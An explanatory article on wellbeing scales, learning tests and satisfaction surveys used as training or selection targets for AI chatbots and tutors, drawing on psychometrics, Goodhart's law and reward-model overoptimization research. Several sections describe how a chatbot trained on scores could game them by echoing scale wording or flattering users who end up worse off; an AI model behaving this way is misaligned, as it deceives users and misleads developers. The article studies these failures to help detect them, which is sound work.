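# Wellbeing scales, learning tests and satisfaction surveys as optimization targets for AI

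## What these instruments measure and how AI systems come to optimize them

Replika, a companion chatbot, sometimes asks its users whether a conversation makes them feel better, the same or worse. The company uses the answers to help train its AI.

Psychologists have long measured happiness and depression with scales, teachers have tested what a class has learned, and businesses have asked customers how satisfied they are. Usually someone reads the score and decides what to do. Developers of AI tutors, chatbots, companions and content feeds have begun to use such scores as targets. They train a system to raise the score, or they build several versions and keep the one that scores highest. But a score can rise without any improvement in what it is meant to measure. A user may leave a flattering conversation in a better mood but no better off, and a pupil may learn the answers to a test without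 learning much else.

### Three families of instrument

An *instrument* is a scale, test or survey with fixed rules for turning answers into a score. Each question is an *item*, and the items a person receives on one occasion make up a *form*. The *construct* is the attribute the instrument's makers want to measure, such as life satisfaction or skill in algebra. People can't observe a construct directly, so they infer it from the answers.

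The Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS) is a useful example of a wellbeing scale because it is short and researchers have studied it from many angles. *Life satisfaction around the world* (Swami, Stieger and colleagues, 2025) calls it by far the most widely used measure of life satisfaction. Respondents rate their agreement with five statements, including "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" and "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing," from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The ratings add up to a total between 5 and 35. A printed copy of the form, *Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2024), labels totals of 31 to 35 "extremely satisfied" and a total of 20 neutral. The scale sets no time frame, as Carnegie Mellon University's *The Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS)* points out, so respondents decide what period of their life to judge.

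The WHO-5, from the World Health Organization, has five positive statements, such as "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits". Respondents rate how often each was true from 0 to 5, and the total is multiplied by four to give a score from 0 to 100. Clinicians treat a score below 50 as a reason for further assessment. The PERMA Profiler gives separate scores for five parts of a flourishing life: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. On symptom scales, higher scores mean worse symptoms. On the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire common in primary care, patients rate how often in the past two weeks they have had each of nine problems, such as "Little interest or pleasure in doing things", from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Totals range from 0 to 27, with mild symptoms starting at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20.

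Learning tests usually come in pairs. Pupils take a *pre-test* before the teaching and a *post-test* after it, and the difference is the gain. Raw gains favour pupils who start low, since a pupil who begins at 80% can gain at most 20 points. Many education researchers therefore report the *normalized gain*, the share of the possible improvement that the pupil achieved. With scores in percent:

g = (post-test − pre-test) / (100 − pre-test)

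A pupil who moves from 40% to 70% has a normalized gain of 30/60, or 0.5, and so does one who moves from 80% to 90%. The items on a test are only a sample of the subject. Koretz and Béguin (2010) note in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* that Pythagorean theorem items on the Massachusetts tenth-grade mathematics test generally have whole-number answers. The test is meant to measure mathematics, which also includes right triangles whose sides are not whole numbers.

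Satisfaction surveys are the shortest of these instruments and the least studied as measurement. They include star ratings, thumbs up or down under a chatbot's reply, and single questions in a feed, such as whether a post was worth the reader's time. Replika lets users downvote a single message or mark it as funny, offensive or meaningless. The Net Promoter Score, which is popular with businesses, uses one question: how likely the customer is to recommend the product, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the percentage of people answering 9 or 10 minus the percentage answering 6 or below. Longer questionnaires on usability and satisfaction exist, but a busy product has room for only one question, and the product's makers seldom write down what construct that question measures. A thumbs up could mean that the answer was correct, kind, or short enough for a user in a hurry.

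### Reliability, validity and invariance

*Reliability* is how consistent scores are across items, occasions or raters. In the classical model, a score X is the sum of a consistent part T and random error E, and reliability is the share of the variation between people that comes from T, Var(T)/Var(X). Across the national groups that Swami and colleagues studied, the median reliability of the SWLS was .85, so about 15% of the variation in a typical group was random error. Reliability ranged from .47 for the Arabic version in the United Arab Emirates to .93 in Japan. Consistency over time is harder to interpret because people's lives change. *Review of the satisfaction with life scale* (Pavot and Diener, 1993) gives a correlation of .54 between SWLS scores four years apart, but some of the change in scores must be real.

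High reliability does not show what T consists of. Agreement with any SWLS item is scored as satisfaction, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read will score consistently high on all five items, and T will include this tendency as well as their satisfaction.

*Validity* is how well evidence supports the conclusion that somebody draws from a score. Psychometricians have no single agreed definition, as Bandalos (2018) notes in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, but the professional testing standards attach validity to a particular interpretation of a score, not to the questionnaire itself. For example, Diener, Emmons and colleagues (1985) introduced the SWLS in *The Satisfaction With Life Scale* and found moderate to high correlations with other measures of subjective wellbeing. They also noted that the scale does not cover positive mood or loneliness.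 A high total can support the conclusion that someone is content with life as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence that the person is not lonely, which is what the maker of a companion chatbot might most want to know.

*Criterion validity* is how well a score agrees with or predicts a separately measured outcome. Life satisfaction has no independent measure that everyone accepts. Depression comes closer to having one, because clinicians can interview patients. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites a pooled analysis of 42 studies and 44,503 people in which a PHQ-9 cutoff of 10 picked out 85% of those whom the interviews identified as depressed and correctly cleared 85% of the rest. But among the neurology patients in *The validity and reliability of the PHQ-9 on screening of depression*, the same cutoff found only 54% of cases. A cutoff of 5 found 91% but produced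 more false alarms. So even though the nine items are the same, a cutoff that a developer borrows from one population may mean something different in another.

*Measurement invariance* is the condition that people with the same level of the construct give the same expected answers whatever their group, occasion or treatment. The usual model treats an answer to item i as

answer = τᵢ + λᵢ × satisfaction + error

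where λᵢ (the loading) is how steeply the answer rises with satisfaction and τᵢ (the intercept) is where it starts. If two groups share the loadings but not the intercepts, equally satisfied people in them will give different answers, and a comparison of averages will mislead. Swami and colleagues tested this on 56,968 people in 65 nations and 40 languages. Between age groups and between gender identities, loadings and intercepts both held. Between nations the loadings held well enough but the intercepts did not: when the researchers forced them to be equal, a standard index of fit fell by .108, about ten times the drop they were prepared to accept. They could compare national averages only after leaving out three groups and letting some intercepts differ. Part of the reason may be that people understand the statements differently. In earlier interviews that they cite, German respondents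 took life satisfaction to be about basic needs such as a place to live, while Chinese respondents spoke of good living conditions such as a high income.

### Four routes from measure to target

The most direct way to turn a score into a target is to make it the *reward*, the number that training pushes an AI system to increase. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the common version for chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare candidate replies, and training makes replies like the ones they prefer more likely. Thumbs-up clicks can serve the same purpose. Using full wellbeing scales as rewards is still mostly a proposal. Anderson and colleagues want developers to follow up with consenting users days or weeks after a conversation, use the answers for evaluation first, and train on them only where researchers have validated them. They recommend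 the SWLS and the PERMA Profiler for evaluation in studies, which is more cautious than training on them.

Survey answers are scarce, though, and training needs a great many scores. Developers can fill the gap with a second model that learns to predict what a user would have answered, and then optimize the prediction. Anderson and colleagues suggest a related model, which forecasts from the first part of a conversation how it will eventually turn out and so supplies a reward long before the outcome is known. In *Long-term Measurements*, a paper with several Google authors, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) discuss models that estimate a person's standing on a psychological scale from the person's own words, without a questionnaire. They would like measures of how users change over time to inform alignment, the work of steering models towards human values. They also warn that text-based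 estimates without proper validation are only weak approximations, tied to one context. Optimizing a prediction can therefore go wrong in two ways, because the prediction can diverge from the answer the user would have given, and that answer can diverge from the construct the survey is meant to measure.

Companies can also use a score to decide which version of a product to release. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and releases the one that scores better. If the score comes from a satisfaction survey, the company is selecting for high survey scores even if no model was trained on them. One such choice may matter little, but a long series of them, each starting from the last winner, slowly optimizes the product for the survey. This is easy to overlook because each step looks like ordinary quality control.

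The least direct route to optimization is through public benchmarks and institutional goals. Anderson and colleagues ask that companies selling systems for wellbeing publish results on wellbeing benchmarks alongside the usual ones for helpfulness. Published rankings give developers a reason to raise their scores. Institutions outside AI have used both tests and self-report measures as targets for years, and companies that sell software to them take on those targets. The National Quality Forum, a US body that endorses measures of health care quality, recommends the PHQ-9 as a performance measure. Kyllonen and Zu (2025), in *Assessment of Social-Emotional, Soft, Character, Behavioral, and Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Skills*, report that ten California school districts obtained a federal waiver to run their own accountability system, which includes social-emotional skills, and that Chile's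 education ministry has a mandate to include such skills in its national system.

These routes differ in *optimization pressure*, meaning how strongly a system is trained or selected to raise a score. A reward applies this pressure at every step of training, and an A/B test applies it at each launch. A benchmark applies it only when developers change something in response to the results, although a company can make the pressure as strong as any reward's by training directly on benchmark-like questions.

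### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Two warnings from the 1970s apply here. One came from Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who was writing about how governments evaluate social programmes. His law, which Koretz and Béguin quote from a 1979 publication, holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of Campbell's examples, a scheme in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement test, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal. He thought achievement scores could be valuable indicators where teachers were aiming at general competence, but that they lost this value once the score became the goal.

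In a 1975 paper on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, the British economist Charles Goodhart proposed that any regular pattern seen in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), who quote this original wording in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that Campbell arguably had the idea first and that later writers have extended both laws well beyond their original subjects. People now mostly know Goodhart's law in a looser form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

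Campbell had in mind people with something to gain, such as contractors who wanted to be paid. Goodhart's wording does not require bad faith, only that somebody relies on a correlation that held while nobody was acting on it. Similarly, training can shift a chatbot's replies towards whatever raises survey scores, even if the chatbot wants nothing from the survey.

### Scores from people whom nobody was steering

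Most of the evidence that these instruments work comes from correlations measured when nobody was trying to raise the scores. Diener and his colleagues developed the Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS) with college-aged and elderly people in the United States. The 56,968 people in the 65-nation study filled it in once, anonymously, as part of a survey on body image and nature.

Koretz and Béguin explain why this matters for school tests. A test can stand for a whole subject because, when little depends on it, pupils who do well on the tested parts generally do well on the rest. But this pattern describes how pupils differ under ordinary teaching, so a teacher or tutoring program that raises performance on the tested parts may not raise performance on the rest.

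Some studies do use symptom and wellbeing scales to evaluate attempts to help people. *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth*, a Swedish trial, used the PHQ-9 and cites evidence that it responds to treatment, with a 5-point change considered clinically meaningful. *Supportive Text Messaging and Peer Support for Patients* used the WHO-5 to follow people in the six months after they left psychiatric care. Such evidence is a good reason to think that real improvement moves the scores, but a weaker reason to trust the scores under optimization. In an ordinary trial, researchers choose the treatment beforehand and then measure the results; they do not repeatedly rewrite the treatment and keep whatever wording raised the score. A developer who wanted to optimize a system for SWLS scores in that way would first need a different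 kind of invariance study from the one across 65 nations. It would compare users of a system trained to raise the score with equally satisfied people who had never used it.

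## How optimization separates a score from what it measures

Specialists in school testing saw this problem before Campbell or Goodhart did. In 1951 E. F. Lindquist, a leader in the early development of standardized achievement tests, warned that whatever a widely used test measures tends to become "the real objective of instruction". Scores on the test then correlate less well with the broader achievement they are meant to represent. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, quotes the warning and notes that very little depended on test scores at the time.

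### Test weights and inference weights

Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, proposed a way to tell real gains from inflated ones, and Koretz and Béguin later restated it. They treat a test as a collection of *performance elements*, meaning everything about a performance that affects the score or the conclusions drawn from it. On an algebra test, solving a linear equation is one element. Being at ease with multiple-choice questions is another, although algebra tests are rarely given to measure it.

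The score S is some function of performance on all the elements, π₁, π₂ and so on. Each element has two weights. Its *test weight* is the partial derivative

tᵢ = ∂S/∂πᵢ

which is how much the score rises when performance on that element improves slightly and nothing else changes. Its *inference weight*, wᵢ, is how much the element matters to the construct. Koretz and Béguin warn that inference weights are usually vague and resist formal treatment. Treating them as numbers anyway makes the mechanism easier to see. If score and construct are on the same scale, then for small changes

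change in score = Σ tᵢ Δπᵢ
change in construct = Σ wᵢ Δπᵢ
score inflation = Σ (tᵢ − wᵢ) Δπᵢ

Teaching can inflate the score only if the test weight and the inference weight differ for some elements, and in practice they differ a great deal. A test leaves out most of what matters in a broad subject, so many elements have an inference weight but no test weight. This is true even if the test covers every topic in the official standards, because each topic can appear in many forms. Other elements, such as the layout of the questions, affect the score but have no inference weight. The mismatch does only modest damage while little depends on the score, but it starts to matter when someone looks for the easiest way to raise S.

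### Reallocation, coaching and the general response push

*Reallocation* moves effort from parts of the construct with low test weights to parts with high ones. For example, a course might teach 20 equally important skills and test ten of them. Every skill then has an inference weight of 0.05, but the test weight is 0.1 for each tested skill and 0 for each untested one. Suppose a teacher moves some lessons from an untested skill to a tested one, and pupils gain 10 points on the tested skill and lose 10 on the other. The score rises by 1 point and the construct does not change. If the pupils already knew the tested skill well and gained only 4 points on it, while still losing 10 on the other, the score would rise by 0.4 but the construct would fall by 0.3.

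The pupils in this example really are better at the tested skill, so none of their individual answers is misleading. Koretz explains that reallocation can leave the estimate for each element accurate and still bias the total, because the total is also meant to represent the elements that lost teaching time. Reallocation can also be good, if the teacher moves time to material that deserves more of it. Koretz compares harmful reallocation to a problem economists know from employment, where a firm pays for the measurable part of a job and gets less of the other work.

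*Coaching* raises the score through details of the instrument that don't matter to the construct. For example, answers on the Massachusetts mathematics test are whole numbers. A test-preparation book cited by Koretz and Béguin exploits this by telling pupils to memorize the "popular Pythagorean ratios", 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, and their multiples. Pupils can then get the answer without knowing how to use the theorem, so here the estimate for the element itself is wrong. The detail can also be a real piece of mathematics. The same book drills the rule that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third because it often comes up, although it matters no more than many other facts of plane geometry. Teachers can also coach to scoring guides. "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't", as one teacher put it.

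Coaching depends on repetition from one test form to the next, and test makers often use similar items on purpose to make scores easier to compare across years. A study of items from the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions, which Koretz and Béguin cite, found that near-copies of other items were generally easier than items with the same mathematics in a different style. A chatbot rewarded in training for SWLS scores could learn to do something similar to coaching, for instance by working the wording of the five statements into its conversations.

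Self-report adds a third route, which matters much less on a mathematics test. A *general response push* is an influence that moves the answers to all items without changing the construct, such as a brief lift in mood or a wish to please. In the framework's terms, it is an element with an inference weight of zero and a positive test weight on every item. In the model of survey answers from the previous section, it raises all the intercepts τᵢ together. Effort plays a similar role in learning tests. Koretz and Béguin mention a high-school field test in which most students left the difficult written questions blank, presumably because the results had no consequences. Raising the stakes would have raised the scores without teaching the students anything. But effort matters most on hard items, whereas a good mood can affect the answer to any question about one's life.

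### One unit of effort on a ten-item form

This example uses invented numbers to compare the routes. The form has ten fixed items, and the system being trained can use each unit of effort in one of three ways.

| One unit of effort spent on | Effect on the items | Rise in score | Rise in construct, in score points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real improvement | +0.1 on all ten | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coaching | +0.5 on four known items | 2.0 | 0 |
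| General response push | +0.15 on all ten | 1.5 | 0 |

Training that rewards only the total will favour coaching, which raises the score twice as much per unit as real improvement does. The score rises by 2.0 without any change in the construct. Replacing the four known items would remove coaching's advantage, but the push would still raise the score more than real improvement would.

Ceilings don't change the outcome. Let each item run from 1 to 7 and start at 4. Six units of coaching take the four known items to 7, and further coaching adds nothing. The push now adds 0.9 per unit, from the six items that still have room, against 0.6 for real improvement. Twenty units later the form shows a perfect 70 and the construct is where it began. (A planner who looked ahead would skip the coaching and reach 70 with twenty units of push alone, but most training climbs step by step.)

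The result depends on how hard it is to produce real improvement. A pupil who knows no algebra gains a lot from the first few lessons. Suppose the first unit of teaching raised the score by 3.0, the second by 2.4 and the third by 1.8. A system trained to raise the score would teach for two units, then switch to coaching because that would raise the score more than a third unit of teaching. An early check would correctly find the score and the pupil's knowledge of algebra rising together, but it would be a poor guide to what happened after the switch.

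The construct can also fall while the score rises. Suppose a flattering conversation raises each answer by 0.15 but leaves the user worse off, which lowers each answer by 0.04. The net gain is 0.11 per item, or 1.1 points per unit. That is still more than real improvement offers, so once coaching is ruled out, training for the score will produce flattery, and each unit of flattery will lower the construct by 0.4 points.

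### Selection and causation

In the ten-item example, somebody does something to the people who answer. Scores can also come apart from constructs when nobody does anything except pick the highest. Manheim and Garrabrant build their classification of Goodhart effects on this difference. Two of their four variants need only selection:

- *Regressional*: the score contains error, so choosing high scores also chooses large errors. No choice of measure avoids this unless the measure is exact.
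- *Extremal*: selection reaches scores so high that the usual relation between score and goal no longer holds, either because it was only ever an approximation or because different causes operate there.

The other two involve intervention:

- *Causal*: acting on the score, or on something connected to it, changes the relation that made the score informative.
- *Adversarial*: other agents, with aims of their own, respond to the measure.

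The SWLS illustrates the extremal variant. Researchers validated it on populations with a wide spread of scores. If a companion chatbot's users averaged 34 out of 35, those studies would not show what that average means.

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the causal variant with two tests whose scores correlate partly because both reward test-taking skill. A teacher who trains that skill raises both scores and weakens the correlation between them. Manheim (2023) gives a simpler classroom example in *Building less-flawed metrics*. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of each student's grade will depend on how many questions they ask. The students then ask more questions, including some that get in the way of learning.

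The general response push most resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause. In their model, the measure is normally distributed around X + goal, where X is another influence that the measure's user has overlooked. If X varies at random, it only adds noise. But in one of their adversarial cases, named after the story of people who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones, an agent finds a cause that used to be constant or unobserved and changes it to raise the measure. Flattery played no part in the usual validation studies of a wellbeing scale, but an AI trained to raise scores on that scale can learn to flatter people more.

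In AI products, selection and causation usually happen together. A company that runs an A/B test selects between two finished versions of a chatbot, and each version affects its users differently. By selecting for the score, the company may pick the version that is better at coaching or pushing users toward high scores, even though nobody designed it to do either.

### The best of a hundred

Selection by itself has a simple arithmetic when everything is normally distributed. A developer has 100 versions of a chatbot, scores each one with a survey and releases the winner. Across the versions, score and construct have a correlation of 0.6. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so that is roughly where the winner's score will be. Its expected true standing is

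0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5

standard deviations above the mean.

The rest of the winner's score is error. With everything in standard units, score = 0.6 × construct + 0.8 × error, and by the same reasoning the winner's error averages 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for the share of a selected score that comes from the construct. That share equals the construct's share of the variance, which here is 0.6², or 0.36. So 0.9 of the winner's 2.5 points come from the construct and 1.6 from error.

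Selection still helps, because a version picked at random would have an expected true standing of zero. Selecting from more versions continues to raise the true standing. The best of 10,000 versions would score about 3.85 and have a true standing of about 2.3. The gap between the two also widens, from 1.0 to about 1.5, so taking the score at face value becomes more misleading.

The 0.6 in this calculation has to be the correlation across versions of the chatbot, but validation studies report correlations across people. A scale can distinguish contented people from discontented people very well and still do badly at distinguishing a chatbot that makes people content from one that makes them answer as if they were.

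Surveying more people reduces random error but not bias shared by all the answers. If thousands of users rate each version of an AI, the effects of their individual slips and moods nearly average out. But if a version raises everyone's ratings by flattering them, the average rises too. With large samples, the error that matters is therefore how much each version raises answers without improving what they are meant to measure.

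### When more pressure stops helping and when it does harm

With normally distributed error, the construct keeps rising, but experiments have found that it can fall. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model (a model that scores replies) in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimized replies against the small models, and scored those replies with the large one. The large model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, where a program generates n replies and keeps the top scorer, they fitted the large model's score R with the curve R = d(α − βd), where d measures how far selection has moved the replies from where they started, and α and β are constants. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). They note that simple, normally distributed error can't cause a downturn, so this one must have had another cause.

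Later work suggests that the outcome depends on the tails of the error's distribution, which describe how often very large errors occur. In a *light-tailed* distribution, such as the normal, the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially fast. In a *heavy-tailed* one it falls more slowly. Wealth is an example, since one person can have more than a million others combined. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved two results for a score that is the sum of true value and an independent error. If the error is light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, selecting ever higher scores raises true value without limit. If the error has a much heavier tail than the true value, the expected true value returns to its level before selection. This is because, when huge errors are fairly common, an extremely high score most likely comes from an ordinary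 candidate with a huge error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimization is useless and *strong* when it is harmful. In their analysis of a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, the goal plateaus as optimization continues if the measure's error has an exponential tail. If the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed shape, the goal rises and then falls sharply to its starting level. By their rough rule for power-law errors, selecting fewer than the top half of candidates can be counterproductive when the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

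Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, come closer to the situation of a survey because they assume that true value has a maximum. Their starting point is an exact formula for the expected true value of the best of N candidates:

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N uᴺ⁻¹ du

Q(u) is the average true value of candidates whose score is at rank u, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. As the number of candidates N grows, the factor N uᴺ⁻¹ gives more weight to ranks near 1. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from roughly the top 1% of scores half the time. So V, the winner's average true value, can fall only if Q falls somewhere, which means that the very highest scorers have to be worse on average than those just below them. If the error in the score is independent of true value, then as N grows, V rises towards the maximum true value when the error is normal, levels off somewhere above the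 average for all candidates when the error has exponential tails, and returns to that average when the error is heavy-tailed.

In all these cases, a developer who optimizes too far does no worse than one who picks at random. Optimization can do worse than that only if the error depends on the true value. Gui and colleagues show that this can happen even with normal error if its spread is largest where true value is lowest, because the highest scores then come mostly from the worst candidates. In one of their simulations of such a failure, the score still ranked candidates with 83% accuracy overall. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show that when true value and error are jointly normal and true value varies more than the error, optimization keeps raising true value whatever the correlation between them. But when the error is heavy-tailed and large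 errors occur where true value is low, optimization drives true value to its minimum.

A score can also separate from what it measures without heavy tails. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with only five possible outputs, which rules out heavy tails in the strict sense. The proxy (the score that stands in for the goal) overrates two rare, poor outputs. As selection gets stronger, true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 because the selected output is increasingly often a poor one with a top score. When the proxy overrates a common output instead, true reward falls from the start.

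It would be useful to know where the turning point lies. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) offers an approximate formula for problems with right and wrong answers, where right answers score higher on average but wrong ones have the wider spread:

n* ≈ exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. On a satisfaction score from 0 to 100, helpful replies might average 60 with a standard deviation of 5, and flattering but useless ones 50 with a standard deviation of 8. The useless replies would then catch up at about 260 candidates. If their standard deviation were 7 instead of 8, they would catch up at about 270,000. A developer would have to know the spread of the useless replies' scores very precisely to use this formula as a safety limit.

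A further limit applies when developers optimize a model's prediction of survey answers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is how far training may move the system from its starting point. Once K passes roughly log M, moving the system further brings no reliable gain and risks exploiting the predictor's mistakes. By this formula, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would take about a trillion comparisons. The formula fit very well in tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, but a large model supplied the judgments, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Both papers therefore measure only the gap between a prediction and a rater's judgment. More answers of the same kind won't shrink the gap between a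 person's answer and their actual wellbeing.

### Which assumptions survey data can check

These results come from proofs, simulations and experiments with reward models, not from people filling in wellbeing scales. Maier, Maier and David (2025) note in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the tail theorems they rely on hold only for specific families of distributions. How far the results carry over depends on their assumptions, some of which are much easier to check than others.

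Survey scores have a minimum and a maximum, and as Kwa and colleagues point out, a bounded quantity can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. It can still behave like a heavy-tailed quantity over the range that matters. The maximum also limits how much selection can improve a product. If many versions reach it, their scores don't show which is best, so the version chosen is on average only as good as the typical version with full marks.

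The tail of the error is harder to check, because error is the difference between the score and a construct that nobody observes. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. They treat this as a sign, though not proof, that the errors are light-tailed too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that if the goal has a long lower tail, the error could have a long upper tail even when the measure does not. This could happen in a satisfaction survey, where scores have a maximum but a few users may be doing terribly. If those users still answer that they are satisfied, their errors are enormous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this argument speculative, because the goal and error would not be independent and their theorems would not apply.

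On any bounded scale, error probably isn't independent of the true level. On the SWLS, a person whose true level corresponds to 30 can overstate it by at most 5 points, while a person at 10 can overstate it by 25. The possible upward error is therefore largest where the construct is lowest, which is the pattern that can make selecting for high scores do worse than choosing at random. For depression, researchers could test whether real answers follow this pattern by comparing questionnaire scores with clinical interviews at each level of severity, among users of the system.

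The models also assume that respondents stay the same while the system changes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose users say after each item whether they would like more or less of some quality, and whose answers drift towards what they have already seen. The developer's test used their real taste but gave it ten times too much weight relative to the pull of past recommendations. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the test score correlated at 0.8 with true satisfaction. The algorithm with the best test score had a true satisfaction of 986, while the best available was 56,539. This is a toy model, but developers can check whether real users' answers drift in this way by following them over time.

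Finally, a check on a small pool of candidates can miss problems that appear in a large one. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores is almost undetectable until the number of candidates approaches 1/δ. If the worst flattery makes up one conversation in 10,000, a study of 200 conversations will probably miss it, but choosing the highest-scoring of 10,000 will often select it. Their evidence from existing reward models is fairly reassuring, since downturns were rare and occurred only in writing code, but the public data they used had only 32 answers to each question.

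When developers can measure the outcome separately, at least for a sample, they can use it to estimate where the breaking point lies. Maier and colleagues are too pessimistic about these cases when they conclude that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance because nobody can write the true goal down as a formula. Gui and colleagues use such outcomes to estimate how good the top scorers are, set a cap on N when the top scorers look worse than average, and test the cap on held-out data. A tutoring company could do the same with a transfer test, and a maker of mental health software with clinical interviews. A developer who optimizes SWLS scores has no such outcome and would have to rely on other imperfect measures.

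## Which psychometric properties fail and which still look healthy

A developer with no separate outcome to check a scale against can still look at the statistics psychologists routinely report for it, such as its reliability, its correlations with other measures and its norms. Optimization can damage some of the scale's psychometric properties while the usual statistics look as good as before, or better. The evidence comes partly from algebra and partly from studies of patients and survey volunteers whose answers changed for reasons other than a change in what the scale was meant to measure. None of those people were using an AI system trained to raise their scores.

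### Reliability can rise while validity falls

The most common reliability statistic for a questionnaire is *Cronbach's alpha*. For k items it is

α = k × c / (v + (k − 1) × c)

where v is the average variance of an item and c is the average covariance between two items. Alpha is high when people who score high on one item also score high on the others, whatever the reason.

If each answer on a five-item scale is the sum of the construct and an independent error, both with a variance of 1, then each item has a variance of 2, each pair of items has a covariance of 1, and alpha is 5/6, or 0.83. The mean of the five answers has a variance of 1.2, so its correlation with the construct is 1/√1.2, or 0.91.

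Now suppose that a chatbot improves its users' moods by different amounts, and that each user's better mood raises their answers to all five items equally. If this increase has a variance of 4/3 across users and is unrelated to the construct, alpha rises to 0.92, but the correlation between scores and the construct falls to 0.63. The construct's share of the variance in scores drops from 83% to 39%, even though the higher alpha would usually be read as an improvement in the scale.

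That push is very large, since it varies more between people than the construct does. A much smaller push could distort an A/B test. Suppose one version of the chatbot raises every user's answers by half a standard deviation of the construct, and the other version does not. Across both groups, alpha goes from 0.83 to 0.84 and the correlation from 0.91 to 0.89. Both figures look fine, but the comparison between the versions is wrong by half a standard deviation. If every user gets the same push, alpha and the correlation don't change, and only the mean moves.

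Alpha can also fall, because flattery might work best on the least satisfied users and so shrink the differences between people's answers. If flattery cancelled half of each person's distance from the average, alpha would drop to 0.56 and the correlation to 0.75. Alpha may therefore rise, fall or stay the same, and a developer can learn little about validity from any of these outcomes.

Alpha can stay high even when having taken a survey before changes how people answer it. In *Bias in Self-Reports*, Anvari, Efendic and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned online participants to start a survey on one of two consecutive days, and analysed the answers of 1,856 of them. On the second day, people answering for the first time averaged 2.36 on a five-point anxiety scale, while people who had also answered the day before averaged 2.02. Having already taken the survey lowered scores by a third of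 a standard deviation, yet alpha was .83 on the first day and .85 on the second.

### Criterion and predictive validity

The large push in the example would weaken the score's relation to anything else a developer cares about. If a clinical interview correlates 0.7 with the construct, its correlation with the score would fall from 0.64 to 0.44. The developer would have to interview current users to detect the drop.

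Small studies would often miss the loss, because many self-report measures predict little to begin with. Kyllonen and Zu cite a meta-analysis in which conscientiousness correlated .22 with academic performance, close to the .25 for intelligence. The same push would reduce the .22 to .15. A researcher would need about 3,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Criterion validity can also remain high at each point in time even when every gain is false. If all users' scores rise by three points but nobody's satisfaction changes, the scores still correlate just as well with interview ratings, because people rank as they did before. The relevant correlation is between *changes* in the score and changes in the interview ratings. This also applies to school tests, where Koretz and Béguin warn of gains that do not extend to untested material.

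Maier and colleagues describe how the correlation between a measure and its goal changes among the top scorers as selection gets stronger. It can fall towards zero, or turn negative in the heavy-tailed cases where further selection does harm. A negative correlation is a clear warning, but one near zero is ambiguous because the top scorers all have similar scores, which alone weakens a correlation. For example, if score and construct are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6, the correlation among the top 1% is only about 0.23, yet each extra point of score still comes with the same expected gain in the construct. When scores are used for selection, it is therefore better to estimate the gain per point directly and see whether it shrinks as scores rise.

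### Factor structure and discriminant validity

Researchers use *factor analysis* to estimate how many underlying influences explain the correlations among items. A scale for one construct should need only one factor. In the five-item example, every pair of items correlates 0.50 without the push and 0.70 with it. One factor fits both patterns perfectly, so the analysis does not show that the factor is now mostly mood.

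Coaching is easier to detect if it affects only some items. Suppose it raises two of the five answers, by amounts that vary between users with a variance of 1. The correlation between the two coached items rises to 0.67, and their correlations with the other three fall to 0.41. A researcher would then need a second factor to explain the correlations. Koretz and Béguin expect something similar in tests under pressure, with performance on the emphasized material starting to change separately from performance on the rest. But coaching that raises everyone's answers by the same amount leaves the correlations unchanged, so factor analysis of them would miss it.

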